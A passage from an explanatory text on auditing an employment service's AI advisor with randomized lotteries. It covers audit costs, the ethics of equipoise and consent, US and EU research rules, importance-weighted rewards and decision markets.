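The model-based estimate with 10% random audits was biased but the most accurate for a single year. Its typical error, including both bias and spread, was about 10%, compared with 15% for random selection and 25% for the adaptive bins. Henderson and colleagues still reject it for public policy because nothing guarantees that its bias will stay small, and a bias in one direction doesn't average out over several years as noise does. They suggest using a model to reduce the noise of the adaptive bins. The earlier formula that adds weighted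 residuals to the average score does this without introducing bias, provided the model was not trained on the same year's results.

The experiment also gives a rough cost for a random audit. Auditing the returns with the highest predictions found $30.9 million more than auditing at random. The methods differed for seven years, or 4,200 audits, so random selection gave up about $7,400 per audit. At that rate, 14,000 random audits a year would forgo about $100 million annually. The real figure could be higher, because the agency can choose the most suspicious returns from about 140 million instead of from a pool of 10,000. The calculation also omits a benefit, which is that random audits may deter evasion because no group can be sure of escaping them.

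The experiment used only past audits, and Henderson and colleagues say that the agency would not directly use any of the models they tested.

### The tax programme since 2016

The IRS has since cut the programme sharply. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the research sample fell from about 14,200 returns for tax year 2015 to 3,400 for 2016, which the IRS attributes to declining resources. For tax year 2021, the sample had 4,000 returns, all selected with the help of machine-learning models. Only 1,500 came from a random draw in which every return had a chance of selection, and the other 2,500 were returns that the models predicted were likely to yield a large tax change.

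All else equal, cutting the random sample from 14,000 returns to 1,500 would triple the standard error. IRS officials told GAO they expect the tax-gap estimate to become less certain. They are studying ways to add data from ordinary audits. Those audits are like hand-picked executions because the IRS chooses which returns to examine. Combining them safely with the random sample requires either known selection probabilities or strong assumptions about why the IRS chose each return.

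The agency had not finished checking the new design by August 2025. GAO found that the agency's evaluation plan was incomplete and that it had paused work on a process for validating the models because of competing priorities. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audit and collection staff had fallen to 17,517 by January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024. Each random audit now takes up a larger share of the staff who could be pursuing known evasion.

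The public also has no up-to-date estimate of the tax gap. Bell (2026), in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, cites a New York Times report that the Trump administration held up the 2023 estimate, which was due in autumn 2025. As of mid-November 2026, EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026) still gave the 2022 figure of $606 billion as the most recent. That is what remains of a $696 billion gap after late payments and enforcement.

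### Loans to applicants below the cut-off

A lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Expanding Credit Access*, studied a South African lender that charged about 200% a year and agreed to reconsider 325 of 787 narrowly rejected applicants, chosen by lottery. Branch staff kept the final say and lent to only about half of the 325. Even so, the applicants chosen were better off than the rest on a wide range of measures, and there was some evidence that the loans were profitable.

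Suppose a lender earns €150 on a loan that is repaid and loses €600 on a default. Its scoring model predicts that 30% of applicants just below the cut-off would default, an average loss of €75 per loan. Approving 500 of these applicants at random should therefore cost the lender €37,500.

If only 12% default, the lender instead earns €60 per loan, or €30,000 in total, and learns that its cut-off is too strict. With 5,000 similar applicants each year, lowering the cut-off would earn the lender €300,000 a year. If 45% default, the lender loses €93,750. Whatever the model predicts, the lender can't lose more than €600 on each of the 500 loans, or €300,000 in total, and it can reduce that limit by making smaller loans.

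### When learning repays its cost

Whether a test is worthwhile depends heavily on how many later decisions it can improve. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2019) works out how large a test should be to get the best total result across the people in the test and everyone who comes after them.

Suppose a choice between two plans will affect *N* people in total. The service tries each plan on *n* people chosen at random, then gives everyone else the plan that did better. Let *s* be the standard deviation of individual outcomes. Before the test, the service has no reason to prefer either plan, and it describes its uncertainty about each plan's success rate by a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. Compared with picking a plan without a test, the expected gain is

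$$(N-2n)\times\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2/n}} .$$

The first factor is the number of people left to benefit, which falls as the test grows. The second is the average benefit to each of them, which rises with *n* because a larger test picks the better plan more often. The gain is greatest when

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{N}{4}\,\frac{s^2}{\tau^2} + \left(\frac{3s^2}{4\tau^2}\right)^2} - \frac{3s^2}{4\tau^2}.$$

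For the employment service, take *s* = 0.5 and τ = 0.05.

| People affected in total | People in the test | Expected gain in people in work |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 861 | 232 |
| 100,000 | 3,016 | 2,650 |

When the number of people affected, *N*, is large, the best test size grows with the square root of *N*. A national service should therefore test more people than a local one, but a smaller share of its clients.

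These tests are much smaller than conventional ones. The service needed about 2,450 people per plan for a conventional test of two plans that differ by four percentage points. If it ran that test when only 10,000 people were affected, the expected gain would fall from 232 to 141, because nearly half of those people would be in the test. Feit and Berman found a similar difference for website tests. With 100,000 visitors, their formula gives 2,284 per arm, while a standard calculation gives 18,468.

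A smaller test picks the worse plan more often, but usually when the two plans perform so similarly that the mistake does little harm. It is therefore a good way to choose between plans, even though it measures the simulator's error poorly. With about 431 people on each plan, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates is about ±0.07, which is too wide to check a predicted gap of 0.04.

The formula assumes that results arrive before anyone else needs a plan. But at the employment service, about 5,000 new clients arrive during the six-month wait, so *N* should exclude them. It should also exclude people who will arrive after the job market has changed too much for the result to apply. τ should come from past differences between real plans, because taking it from the simulator's scores would bring back the circularity described earlier.

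A randomized test is worth less when there is already good evidence that the simulator's top-scoring plan is the best one, because the result is less likely to change the decision. If no plausible result would change what the service does, it should not randomize.

### Ways to cap the loss

The simplest way to limit harm is to exclude dangerous plans before the draw. A caseworker might rule out warehouse work for someone with a back injury, or a course whose hours would end a client's benefits. The service should base exclusions on facts recorded before the draw, and log each exclusion. If it excluded every plan with a low simulator score, the audit would miss the good plans that the simulator underrates.

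A *stopping rule* ends the draw, or removes one plan from it, when results are bad enough. For example, the service could withdraw a plan once two people have lost their benefits. The chance of withdrawing the plan within 500 executions is then 9% if the true rate of benefit loss is one in 1,000, and 96% if it is one in 100.

A rule based on employment works more slowly. If the service spreads its 1,000 cases evenly over the year, about 500 people will have entered the draw before the first outcome arrives. The service can limit this by starting with a small wave or by watching for early signs, such as clients leaving a course in the first month. These signs can help it stop harm, but it still needs the six-month outcome to measure the simulator's error.

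The service can also start with steps that are easy to undo. Someone assigned a runner-up course could attend for two weeks, then switch to the top plan if the course was going badly. This reduces the shortfall but changes the action being audited. The simulator would have to score "try the course, then switch if necessary" instead of the course alone. Otherwise, the residual would be the difference between one action's score and another action's outcome.

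Another approach limits the total loss as the audit proceeds. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies systems that must, with high probability, always keep their total reward above a fixed share of what a default action would have earned. The method tries something new only if a pessimistic estimate of the total would stay above that minimum, and otherwise uses the default.

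Suppose the employment service accepts losing at most 1% of the jobs that top plans would produce. At a 52% success rate, that allows 5.2 lost jobs in the first 1,000 cases and 26 in the first 5,000. Until runner-up results arrive, the service must assume that each departure could lose 0.52 of a job, so it can make only 10 departures in the first 1,000 cases and 50 in the first 5,000. Once a first wave shows that the shortfall is probably below 0.14 jobs per departure, the limit of 26 lost jobs allows about 185 departures.

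For an audit, the service should use this allowance to set the lottery's probabilities, and still let chance decide who gets the runner-up.

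## When it is acceptable to randomize advice that affects people

A cap on expected losses limits how many jobs clients are likely to miss out on because of the employment service's lottery. Those who do miss out may still ask why the service used their cases to check its software. Whether the service can justify this depends on what it knows about the plans, what it tells its clients and how it shares the risk among them.

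### The argument for a lottery

Without randomization, all 10,000 clients follow advice based on the scores of a simulator whose errors nobody has measured. Suppose it overrates subsidised placements, and each year 3,000 people get a placement when another plan would have given them a six percentage point higher chance of work. As a result, 180 fewer people would be in work every year. Randomly choosing between the top two plans in 1,000 cases could reveal the error. If the scores were right, only about 20 fewer people would find work because of the randomization, and the loss should be smaller in cases where the two plans' scores are nearly tied.

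Meyer (2019) goes further in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*. She argues that health systems, schools, governments and other organisations with captive audiences often have an ethical duty to experiment, because they control the means of randomization.

This is a good argument for measuring the simulator's error, but a person who is randomly assigned the runner-up advice can still object. She may lose a job so that next year's clients get better advice. Doctors who run clinical trials have faced the same objection for decades.

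### Equipoise

*Equipoise* is genuine uncertainty about which treatment in a trial is better. The usual view in medical ethics is that a doctor may randomize a patient's treatment only under equipoise, because a doctor who knows one treatment is better must recommend it. *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Freedman, 1987) distinguishes two versions of this requirement.

*Theoretical equipoise* exists only when the evidence for the two treatments balances exactly. A hunch or the first pair of results in a trial is enough to upset it. Under this version, the employment service could not choose at random between plans that score 0.62 and 0.61.

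Freedman defends *clinical equipoise*, which exists when the expert community has not agreed on which treatment is better. An investigator may strongly prefer one treatment, as long as she recognises that competent colleagues prefer the other. Freedman argues that doctors earn their licences by mastering knowledge the profession has validated, not by guessing well. A preference therefore has no ethical weight until the evidence for it would convince other clinicians.

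An older version, which *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) attributes to Charles Fried, requires the individual physician to be uncertain. If the employment service followed Fried, a caseworker who was unsure about a plan could offer the lottery, but a colleague who favoured the training course could not. Under Freedman's version, both could offer it.

The service's expert community consists of its caseworkers and the researchers who evaluate job programmes. If they disagree about whether placements or courses are better for former clerks, clinical equipoise holds even though the simulator scores placements higher. Before an audit, nobody has compared the scores of recommended plans with real outcomes, so the simulator's ranking is little better evidence than a hunch. A successful backtest makes it somewhat stronger evidence. If an audit then shows that the ranking is reliable, the service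 can no longer claim not to know which plan is better, so equipoise no longer justifies further draws between the same plans.

Following the advisor in every case doesn't show that a service knows the advisor's ranking is right. The service has to give each client some plan, so even a weak reason is enough to choose one plan over another.

Freedman adds a second condition, that a successful trial must be able to settle the disagreement. Detecting a difference of four percentage points took about 1,290 people on the runner-up plan. A service that intends to find the better plan with 100 coin flips therefore fails this condition, and would put people at risk for a result that should not change anyone's mind.

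### How much a score gap proves

Even under clinical equipoise, a person who gets the runner-up has slightly worse prospects on average if the simulator's ranking is any better than chance. How much worse depends on the gap between the scores and on the simulator's accuracy.

Suppose that for any one person, the real difference between two plans is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation *d*, and that each score has an independent normal error with standard deviation *e*. If the scores differ by *g*, the expected real difference is

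$$\frac{d^2}{d^2+2e^2}\,g .$$

The table takes *d* = 0.1 and compares a poor simulator with a good one.

| Score gap | Poor simulator (*e* = 0.10): chance the higher-scoring plan is better | Expected loss from the other plan | Good simulator (*e* = 0.03): chance the higher-scoring plan is better | Expected loss from the other plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52% | 0.3 points | 59% | 0.8 points |
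| 0.04 | 56% | 1.3 points | 81% | 3.4 points |
| 0.30 | 89% | 10 points | over 99% | 25 points |

With a gap of 0.01, the ranking is nearly useless for telling which plan is better, and the expected loss is less than one percentage point with either simulator. Most clients would probably accept that loss if someone explained it. Freedman discusses the statistician Paul Meier's similar suggestion that most people would give up a modest expected gain to learn something of value. Freedman rejects this as a general basis for trials, partly because very ill patients may not feel altruistic. Meier's suggestion is more plausible for a job-seeker who gives up less than one percentage point.

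At a gap of 0.3, however, even a poor simulator's ranking would be right 89% of the time, and the person with the lower-scoring plan would lose ten points on average. The service should not randomize in such a case only because it doubts the simulator. It would also need independent evidence that the gap is doubtful, such as a good record for the lower-ranked plan or serious disagreement among caseworkers, and the client's informed agreement. But refusing to randomize in every such case would leave the largest predicted gaps untested.

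The middle row is the hardest because the service does not know before the audit whether its simulator is good. It should assume so when judging the harm, since that assumption gives the larger expected loss. A consistent error in favour of runner-up plans could make the loss larger than either column shows.

### Untested advice and trusted advice

In the trial phase, the people left out of the lottery get the usual service, so they lose nothing that anyone has shown to work. The 400 who receive untested advice bear the risk, which the service can reduce by excluding dangerous plans before the draw.

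Withholding advice is harder to justify once it has been shown to work. In the trial phase, the share of people who found work was seven percentage points higher with the advisor's plans than with usual practice. If the service then returned 1,000 people to usual practice as a comparison group, about 70 fewer of them would find work. Medicine has had the same dispute. *The Ethics of Placebo-Controlled Trials* (2001) notes that placebo trials have been controversial since the first one, probably in 1931, especially when the patients on placebo went without effective treatment. A coin flip between the advisor's top two plans avoids most of this problem, because both groups get a plan that the advisor rates highly.

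An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows that it can be hard to know in advance whether people are worse off without an algorithm's advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed its early results. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, estimates the risk that someone will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. The experiment randomized whether the judge saw the assessment, and the judge made the decision either way.

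The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Some evidence suggested that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom it rated as risky. If that pattern is real, withholding the assessment may have hurt some defendants and helped others, and nobody could have known beforehand which.

The design is easier to defend than an execution audit because it did not randomize who went to jail. Like the Swiss pilot, though, it measured only the effect of showing advice to professionals. An employment service can reasonably randomize the plan itself, but a court could not decently randomize whom it detains, because detention is a far greater harm than six months on the second-best plan.

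### Consent

A consent form for the lottery should tell clients that their plan may be picked at random from two, that one has a slightly higher predicted chance of success, and that the service does not know whether the prediction is right. Freedman thinks an investigator with a decided preference, based on more than a hunch, may be obliged to disclose it. But the service wants to hide the ranks from clients and caseworkers, who might put less effort into a runner-up. For near-ties, it can state the largest possible gap between the two predictions before the draw and reveal which plan ranked first after recording the outcome. When the gap is large, it should disclose the ranking before the draw and accept that this may affect the results.

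Consent must also be voluntary. Freedman notes that medicine does not force patients into trials, even when experts disagree. Employment services can often cut the benefits of clients who refuse a plan, and someone who fears losing her income cannot freely refuse a lottery. The service should promise in writing that clients can refuse the lottery, or leave it later, without any effect on their benefits.

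An audit that includes only clients who consent may not represent everyone. Suppose 70% of clients agree, and the simulator bias is −0.06 among them and −0.13 among the rest. The audit would estimate the bias at −0.06, although it is about −0.08 across all clients. This is less of a problem for the top plans after the service adopts the advisor, because the service can track the outcomes of clients who refused the lottery and got the top plan as usual. It will still have no runner-up outcomes for those clients.

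The service must ask people for consent before the draw. If it asks only those who have drawn the runner-up plan, the most reluctant will refuse, and those who remain will no longer be comparable with the people who got the top plan.

### Who bears the risk

Some systems automatically choose what to try on which users, and adjust those choices as they collect data. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) call this autonomous experimentation in *Exploring or Exploiting?*. They warn that some common safeguards do not resolve the questions it raises about effects on users. The difficulties include consent, unequal burdens and accountability.

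Consent is difficult because the system may change a person's chance of getting an experimental option after she has agreed to take part. A possible remedy, drawn from trials of health apps, is to limit how far that chance can move. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that learned when to send people messages encouraging them to brush their teeth. The algorithm could change the probability of sending a message, but only between 0.2 and 0.8. The employment service could similarly promise that no client's chance of getting the runner-up will exceed one in 20, however the advisor changes during the year. Setting a minimum chance as well would keep every propensity large enough for a useful analysis.

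Health apps can also spread the burden of randomization evenly, because they can randomize each person many times. The employment service can't do this, because a job-seeker usually has a single draw, which decides the next six months. In *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, Klasnja, Smith and colleagues (2019) tested an app called HeartSteps on 44 adults for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app randomized whether to suggest an activity, such as a short walk. A suggestion to walk raised the number of steps over the next 30 minutes by 24% on average, though the effect faded during the study. Each person had up to 210 draws over the six weeks. If each draw were a fair coin flip, most people would receive between 91 and 119 suggestions.

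A lottery that gives everyone the same odds can still harm some people more than others, because six months on a worse plan is harder on someone without savings. If the service exempts such people, it learns nothing about how well the runner-up would work for them. It may be better to include them and reduce the harm, for instance by guaranteeing their benefits until they have had a chance to try the top plan.

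Some designs also make selection more likely for certain groups. The earlier plan that reserved 100 executions for people over 60 gives each of them a 20% chance of selection, compared with about 3% for everyone else. That is defensible if the service uses the results to correct the simulator's scores for older clients, because the group that bears the burden also benefits. It would be hard to defend if the service picked older people only because their plans were easy to follow up.

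Burdens can also accumulate. A client who returns every year for five years, with a 5% chance of the runner-up each time, has a 23% chance of getting it at least once. The service could exempt anyone who has already had a runner-up, provided it records the exemption before the draw. It should also offer the top plan to everyone who is still out of work after six months on the runner-up. People who know about this offer may behave differently, so the simulator should score the runner-up with the offer included.

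A named official should approve the probabilities and be accountable for the results. If a lottery chose a client's plan, it would be false to tell her that the computer recommended it. When she asks why she got that plan, the service can use the log of the draw to answer truthfully.

### How the public reacts

People often dislike experiments even when they accept every option in them. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) surveyed 5,873 people in 16 experiments. Each participant read a short story in which someone applied policy A to everyone, applied policy B to everyone, or ran a randomized experiment to compare them. Participants then rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

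In one story, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions. Participants gave an average rating of 3.93 to printing the list on ID badges, 4.35 to putting up posters, and 2.74 to an experiment comparing the two. In a story about retirement savings, 19% objected to each policy and 37% to the experiment. But in a story about a basic income, reactions to the policies and the experiment were almost the same. Healthcare workers reacted much like the public.

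Meyer and colleagues examined the reasons people gave in four of the experiments. Among those who read about a randomized comparison, 18% complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy applied to everyone made this complaint, although those stories did not mention consent either. Others thought experts already knew, or should know, which option worked. The ratings barely changed when the story added that the director would later use the better option for everyone.

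In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) disputed this interpretation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%. An experiment that randomly gives people one of the two is unacceptable to 60%, even if none of them objects to experiments as such. The fair comparison is therefore between the experiment and the policy that each person likes least.

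Meyer and colleagues had shown each person only one story, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to approximate this comparison. They paired ratings of A with ratings of B, using a correlation they measured in 99 new participants. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less-liked policies, which suggests no aversion to experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues thought the stories in the other two scenarios were flawed. In one, the hospital director appears to withhold one of two life-saving reminders for no stated reason, but only in the version with an experiment.

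Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then made the missing comparison by having 1,955 people rate all three decisions in one of five scenarios. In all but the one about self-driving cars, the average rating of the experiment was below the average rating of each person's less-liked policy, so the objection by Dietvorst and colleagues cannot explain all of the aversion. Overall, 44% of participants ranked the experiment worst of the three, but 37% ranked it best.

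Later studies have not settled how general experiment aversion is. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, reports insufficient evidence for a common pattern. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the one direct replication by Mažar's team reproduced the effect. The team's other six studies changed several features at once, so their null results don't show which change mattered.

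People object to some experiments more than others, and this variation may be the most useful evidence for an auditor. Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public in 2020 and 2021 for *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below both of the options it compared, and 6% to 35% rated it above both. Aversion was lowest for new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, where nobody could think that doctors already knew the answer. This suggests that the employment service should say openly that it does not know which option is better, although the survey did not test whether saying so changes minds.

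Ratings of appropriateness may also be a poor guide to what people would choose. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, studied a German programme that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. Only 39% of participants judged an experiment the morally best way to compare two methods of encouraging households to take part, but 61% said they would choose it. In a second study, 500 people voted on how to treat 200 real households, knowing that the researchers might pick their vote and carry it out. Of these, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of 75 policy-makers and practitioners in a third study.

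Those votes are stronger evidence than answers about imaginary cases, but the voters were deciding for other people, and the worst a household could end up with was an old refrigerator. The voters could also earn money later by predicting how the households would respond, which gave them a reason to want the information.

None of these studies tested the situation in a top-*k* audit, where some people get an option that a computer ranked below another. By the reasoning of Dietvorst and colleagues, clients who think the lower-ranked option is worse would object to it for that reason, on top of any dislike of experiments. The published figures may therefore understate the opposition to such an audit. The service could measure that opposition by showing its leaflet to a few hundred clients before the first draw. Even if most of them approved, that alone would not make the lottery fair to those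 who object.

### Research rules in the United States

The Common Rule, the main set of US rules for research on people, applies to studies that federal agencies conduct or support. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. If an employment service randomizes advice only to correct its own simulator, the work may fall outside that definition. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that randomizing an evaluation does not necessarily make it research. The service is much more likely to need a review if it plans to publish general findings about AI advice.

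An ethics board can waive consent under section 46.116(f) of the rules if the study meets several conditions:

- The study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations.
- The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- If it uses identifiable private information, they could not practicably do without the identities.
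- The waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare.
- Where appropriate, the researchers inform participants afterwards.

A coin flip between two plans could plausibly meet the first condition if their scores differ by 0.01, but probably not if they differ by 0.3. The second condition may be harder to meet, because caseworkers already interview every client and could ask for consent. Vogt and colleagues say that boards customarily waive consent for low-risk trials when requiring it would make the results a poor guide to ordinary practice. The employment service could argue that an audit of volunteers has this problem, but it would need evidence that volunteers differ from other clients in ways that would affect the results.

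A separate provision, 46.116(e), lets boards waive consent for studies of public benefit or service programmes that state or local officials conduct or approve, even when the studies pose more than minimal risk. Some federal projects of this kind are exempt from the rules if the agency lists them publicly before they start. A public employment service might therefore be legally free to randomize without consent even when there is a strong ethical case for asking for it.

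Private companies often operate outside these rules. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms don't ask users for consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them. For sensitive topics, it suggests that researchers use platforms they control, so they can obtain consent or explain the study afterwards. Advice about someone's livelihood is sensitive enough to deserve the same treatment.

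### The EU AI Act

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act covers real-world tests of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, and systems that assign people to vocational training. The employment advisor would probably count as high-risk, though this depends on how much its recommendations influence the decision.

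The article applies to tests before a system goes on the market or into service, so it fits the trial phase better than the coin flips after adoption. Before a test outside a regulatory sandbox, the provider must submit a plan to the national authority that supervises the market and get its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. The provider must also register the test, protect vulnerable participants, and ensure that qualified people oversee it. It must still complete any ethics review that other laws require.

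Two of the conditions would affect the employment service's design. First, the test may last no more than six months, extendable once by another six. If the service counts follow-up as part of the test, then even with the extension it has only six months to enrol clients and six to wait for the last outcomes. About 5,000 clients arrive in six months, so it would have to select 8% of them instead of 4% to reach 400. Second, clients must agree to take part. If only 70% did, the service would have to select about 11% of those who agreed.

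Second, people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. Clients can't recover months spent on an unsuitable course, so the service should let them leave early and move to another plan.

Article 61 requires freely given consent before the test begins, with a dated record and a copy for the participant. The provider must explain the purpose, the expected duration and any inconvenience, the right to refuse or withdraw without giving a reason, and how to ask for the system's recommendation to be reversed or disregarded. Article 60 makes an exception to consent for some law-enforcement tests but, unlike the American rules, has no general waiver for low-risk studies. In Europe, a service that wants to run its trial phase under Article 60 should therefore plan to use volunteers.

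*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for others. Articles 60 and 61 are in a different chapter, on support for innovation, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A service planning a trial now should assume that both articles already apply, and check the amended text with a lawyer.

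### Questions for a review board

A board that considers the employment service's audit should have written answers to these questions before it approves the first draw:

1. Which decision could the result change, and are there enough executions to change it?
2. Apart from the simulator's scores, what evidence is there about which plan is better, and do experienced caseworkers disagree?
3. What is the largest score gap across which the lottery may give someone the lower-ranked plan, and how many jobs would that lose if the scores were exactly right?
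4. Does the lottery introduce untested advice, or does it take away something that already works?
5. Which people and plans has the service excluded, and will those people go on receiving advice that nobody has checked?
6. Is any group more likely to be selected, and will that group benefit from the results?
7. Can a client refuse or leave without any effect on her benefits, and has the service tested whether clients understand this?
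8. If the service wants to skip consent, why can't the caseworker ask at the first interview?
9. Who can stop the lottery, which results would oblige them to, and how soon would they see those results?
10. What will the service offer someone who is still out of work after six months on the runner-up plan?

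## Training the advisor on audited scores

The employment service can use the lottery's outcomes to train a better advisor as well as to check the simulator. Clients have accepted the risks of the lottery, so the service should get as much as it can from the outcomes.

An advisor that trains on a simulator recommends a plan, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to recommend plans with high rewards. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains that language models are usually trained this way on a *proxy reward*, which stands in for a true reward that is hard to specify. Here the proxy is the simulator score *f*, and raising it is useful only if more people find work as a result.

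### Rewarding each recommendation

One way to include real outcomes is to give each recommendation the reward

$$R = f + \frac{A}{p}(Y-f),$$

where *A* is 1 if the lottery picked the recommendation for execution and 0 if not. With *p* = 0.04, a plan that scores 0.62 and isn't executed has a reward of 0.62. If caseworkers execute it and the person finds work, the reward is 0.62 + 25 × 0.38 = 10.12. If she doesn't, it is −14.88.

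These rewards look absurd, but they are right on average. For a given person and plan, the lottery is independent of the outcome, and *A*/*p* averages 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = f + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A}{p}\right]\mathbb{E}[Y-f]$$

$$= f + \mathbb{E}[Y] - f = \mathbb{E}[Y].$$

The same argument justified the corrected average, whose second term *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls a "rectifier".

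The price is noise. For a given outcome, the lottery alone gives *R* a variance of $(Y-f)^2(1-p)/p$. The total is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \frac{1-p}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f)^2\big].$$

In the earlier audit, the residuals had a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.40, so their mean square was 0.17. With *p* = 0.04, the lottery adds 24 × 0.17 = 4.08 to the variance of each reward, while the outcome itself contributes 0.25. A year's 10,000 rewards are therefore about as informative about the advisor's average success as 577 real outcomes.

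That is enough to estimate an average, but the advisor has to learn which plan suits which person. The service would need about 42,000 of these rewards per plan to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference between two plans. Collecting that many for both plans would take more than eight years' worth of clients.

More practice in the simulator does not make the average reward more precise. If the advisor makes a million practice recommendations and caseworkers still execute only 400 of them, the propensity falls to 0.0004 and the added variance rises to about 425, which offsets the benefit of averaging more rewards.

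Clipping the extreme rewards to reduce noise would remove most of the correction, because the correction consists of rare, large rewards. In the example, if the plan's real chance of success is 0.52, a reward limited to between −5 and 5 averages about 0.60. Leaving out the simulator and using a reward of *AY*/*p* is even worse. That reward is right on average, but at a 52% success rate the lottery would add about 12.5 to its variance. The reliable ways to reduce the noise are to execute more plans or to improve the simulator.

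### Fitting a correction first

The service could instead use the audited residuals to estimate the simulator's error, correct every score, and train on the corrected scores. If the mean residual is −0.10 for placements and zero for courses, the service subtracts 0.10 from every placement's score. The reward for a given person and plan is then the same every time, with no jumps to 10 or −15.

However, both methods use the same 400 outcomes. If half the audited plans are placements and half are courses, the difference between the two corrections has a standard error of 0.04. That error affects every corrected score, so further training can't average it out. The corrected scores look less noisy for individual clients only because the service has assumed that the simulator's error is the same for everyone who gets the same type of plan.

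Where the assumption is wrong, the scores are biased. For example, if the simulator overrates placements by 0.20 for former clerks and scores them correctly for everyone else, and clerks received half the audited placements, the mean residual is −0.10. After the correction, placements score 0.10 too high for clerks and 0.10 too low for everyone else.

The service can combine the methods by replacing *f* with the corrected score in the formula for *R*. As long as the service fits the correction on other cases, the reward stays right on average even if the correction is wrong. But the gain in precision is small, since removing the whole mean error only lowers the mean squared residual from 0.17 to 0.16, which cuts the added variance from 4.08 to 3.84. With only 400 executions a year, the service will probably do better to train on corrected scores and test the new advisor with a fresh audit.

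### Paying forecasters to be honest

Economists have studied a similar problem with human experts. In a *decision market*, experts predict the outcome of each available action, and a decision maker uses the predictions to choose one. The decision maker pays the experts by a *strictly proper scoring rule*, a formula under which an expert expects to earn the most by reporting exactly what she believes. But only predictions about the chosen action can be scored, because the other actions are never taken.

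Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts put the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the forecast for wind. If she gives her true forecast for solar but falsely claims that wind can't be profitable, the company chooses solar, which she believes is the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

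In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues proved that a company can remove this incentive by giving every action a positive probability and dividing each payment by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the company takes the favoured action 95% of the time and the other 5%. If the expert is honest, the company takes solar 5% of the time but pays her 20 times as much when it does, so she still expects to earn 2/9, or 0.22. If she lies about wind, she expects to earn the same 0.22 on solar but lose 0.32 on wind. Dividing by the probability cancels the effect of the company's choice, as it does in the formula for *R*, so her expected payment is the same as if the company took both actions and scored both forecasts.

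They also proved that no payment formula can make every expert strictly prefer the truth if some action has zero probability, because two experts who disagree only about that action would expect the same payment for any given report. The inverse weighting is also necessary, at least for smooth scoring rules. As the smallest probability approaches zero, the largest possible payment grows without limit.

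The result depends on several assumptions:

- Experts are risk-neutral, so a small chance of a huge payment is as good to them as a certain payment with the same average.
- They are *myopic*, meaning that they maximise the payment for the current forecast and ignore its effect on later ones.
- They don't care which action the company takes, apart from its effect on their payment.
- They already have their beliefs and don't have to pay for information.
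- The company observes the outcome of the chosen action, and the experts trust it to randomize. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that they need not know the exact probabilities as long as they trust that every action has a chance.

That trust may be hard to earn. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager's promise to risk hiring the slower of two developers isn't credible, and *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes the same obstacle for loans and construction projects. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes paying experts for forecasts of observable proxies instead, so that the decision-maker can always take the action that looks best. A service that did this would have to check that its proxies predict real employment.

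A simpler solution works when a single expert only has to recommend an action. Chen and colleagues show that the company can pay her a share of the profit and always follow her advice, without randomizing. She then earns the most by recommending the action she believes is most profitable.

### What carries over to a trained advisor

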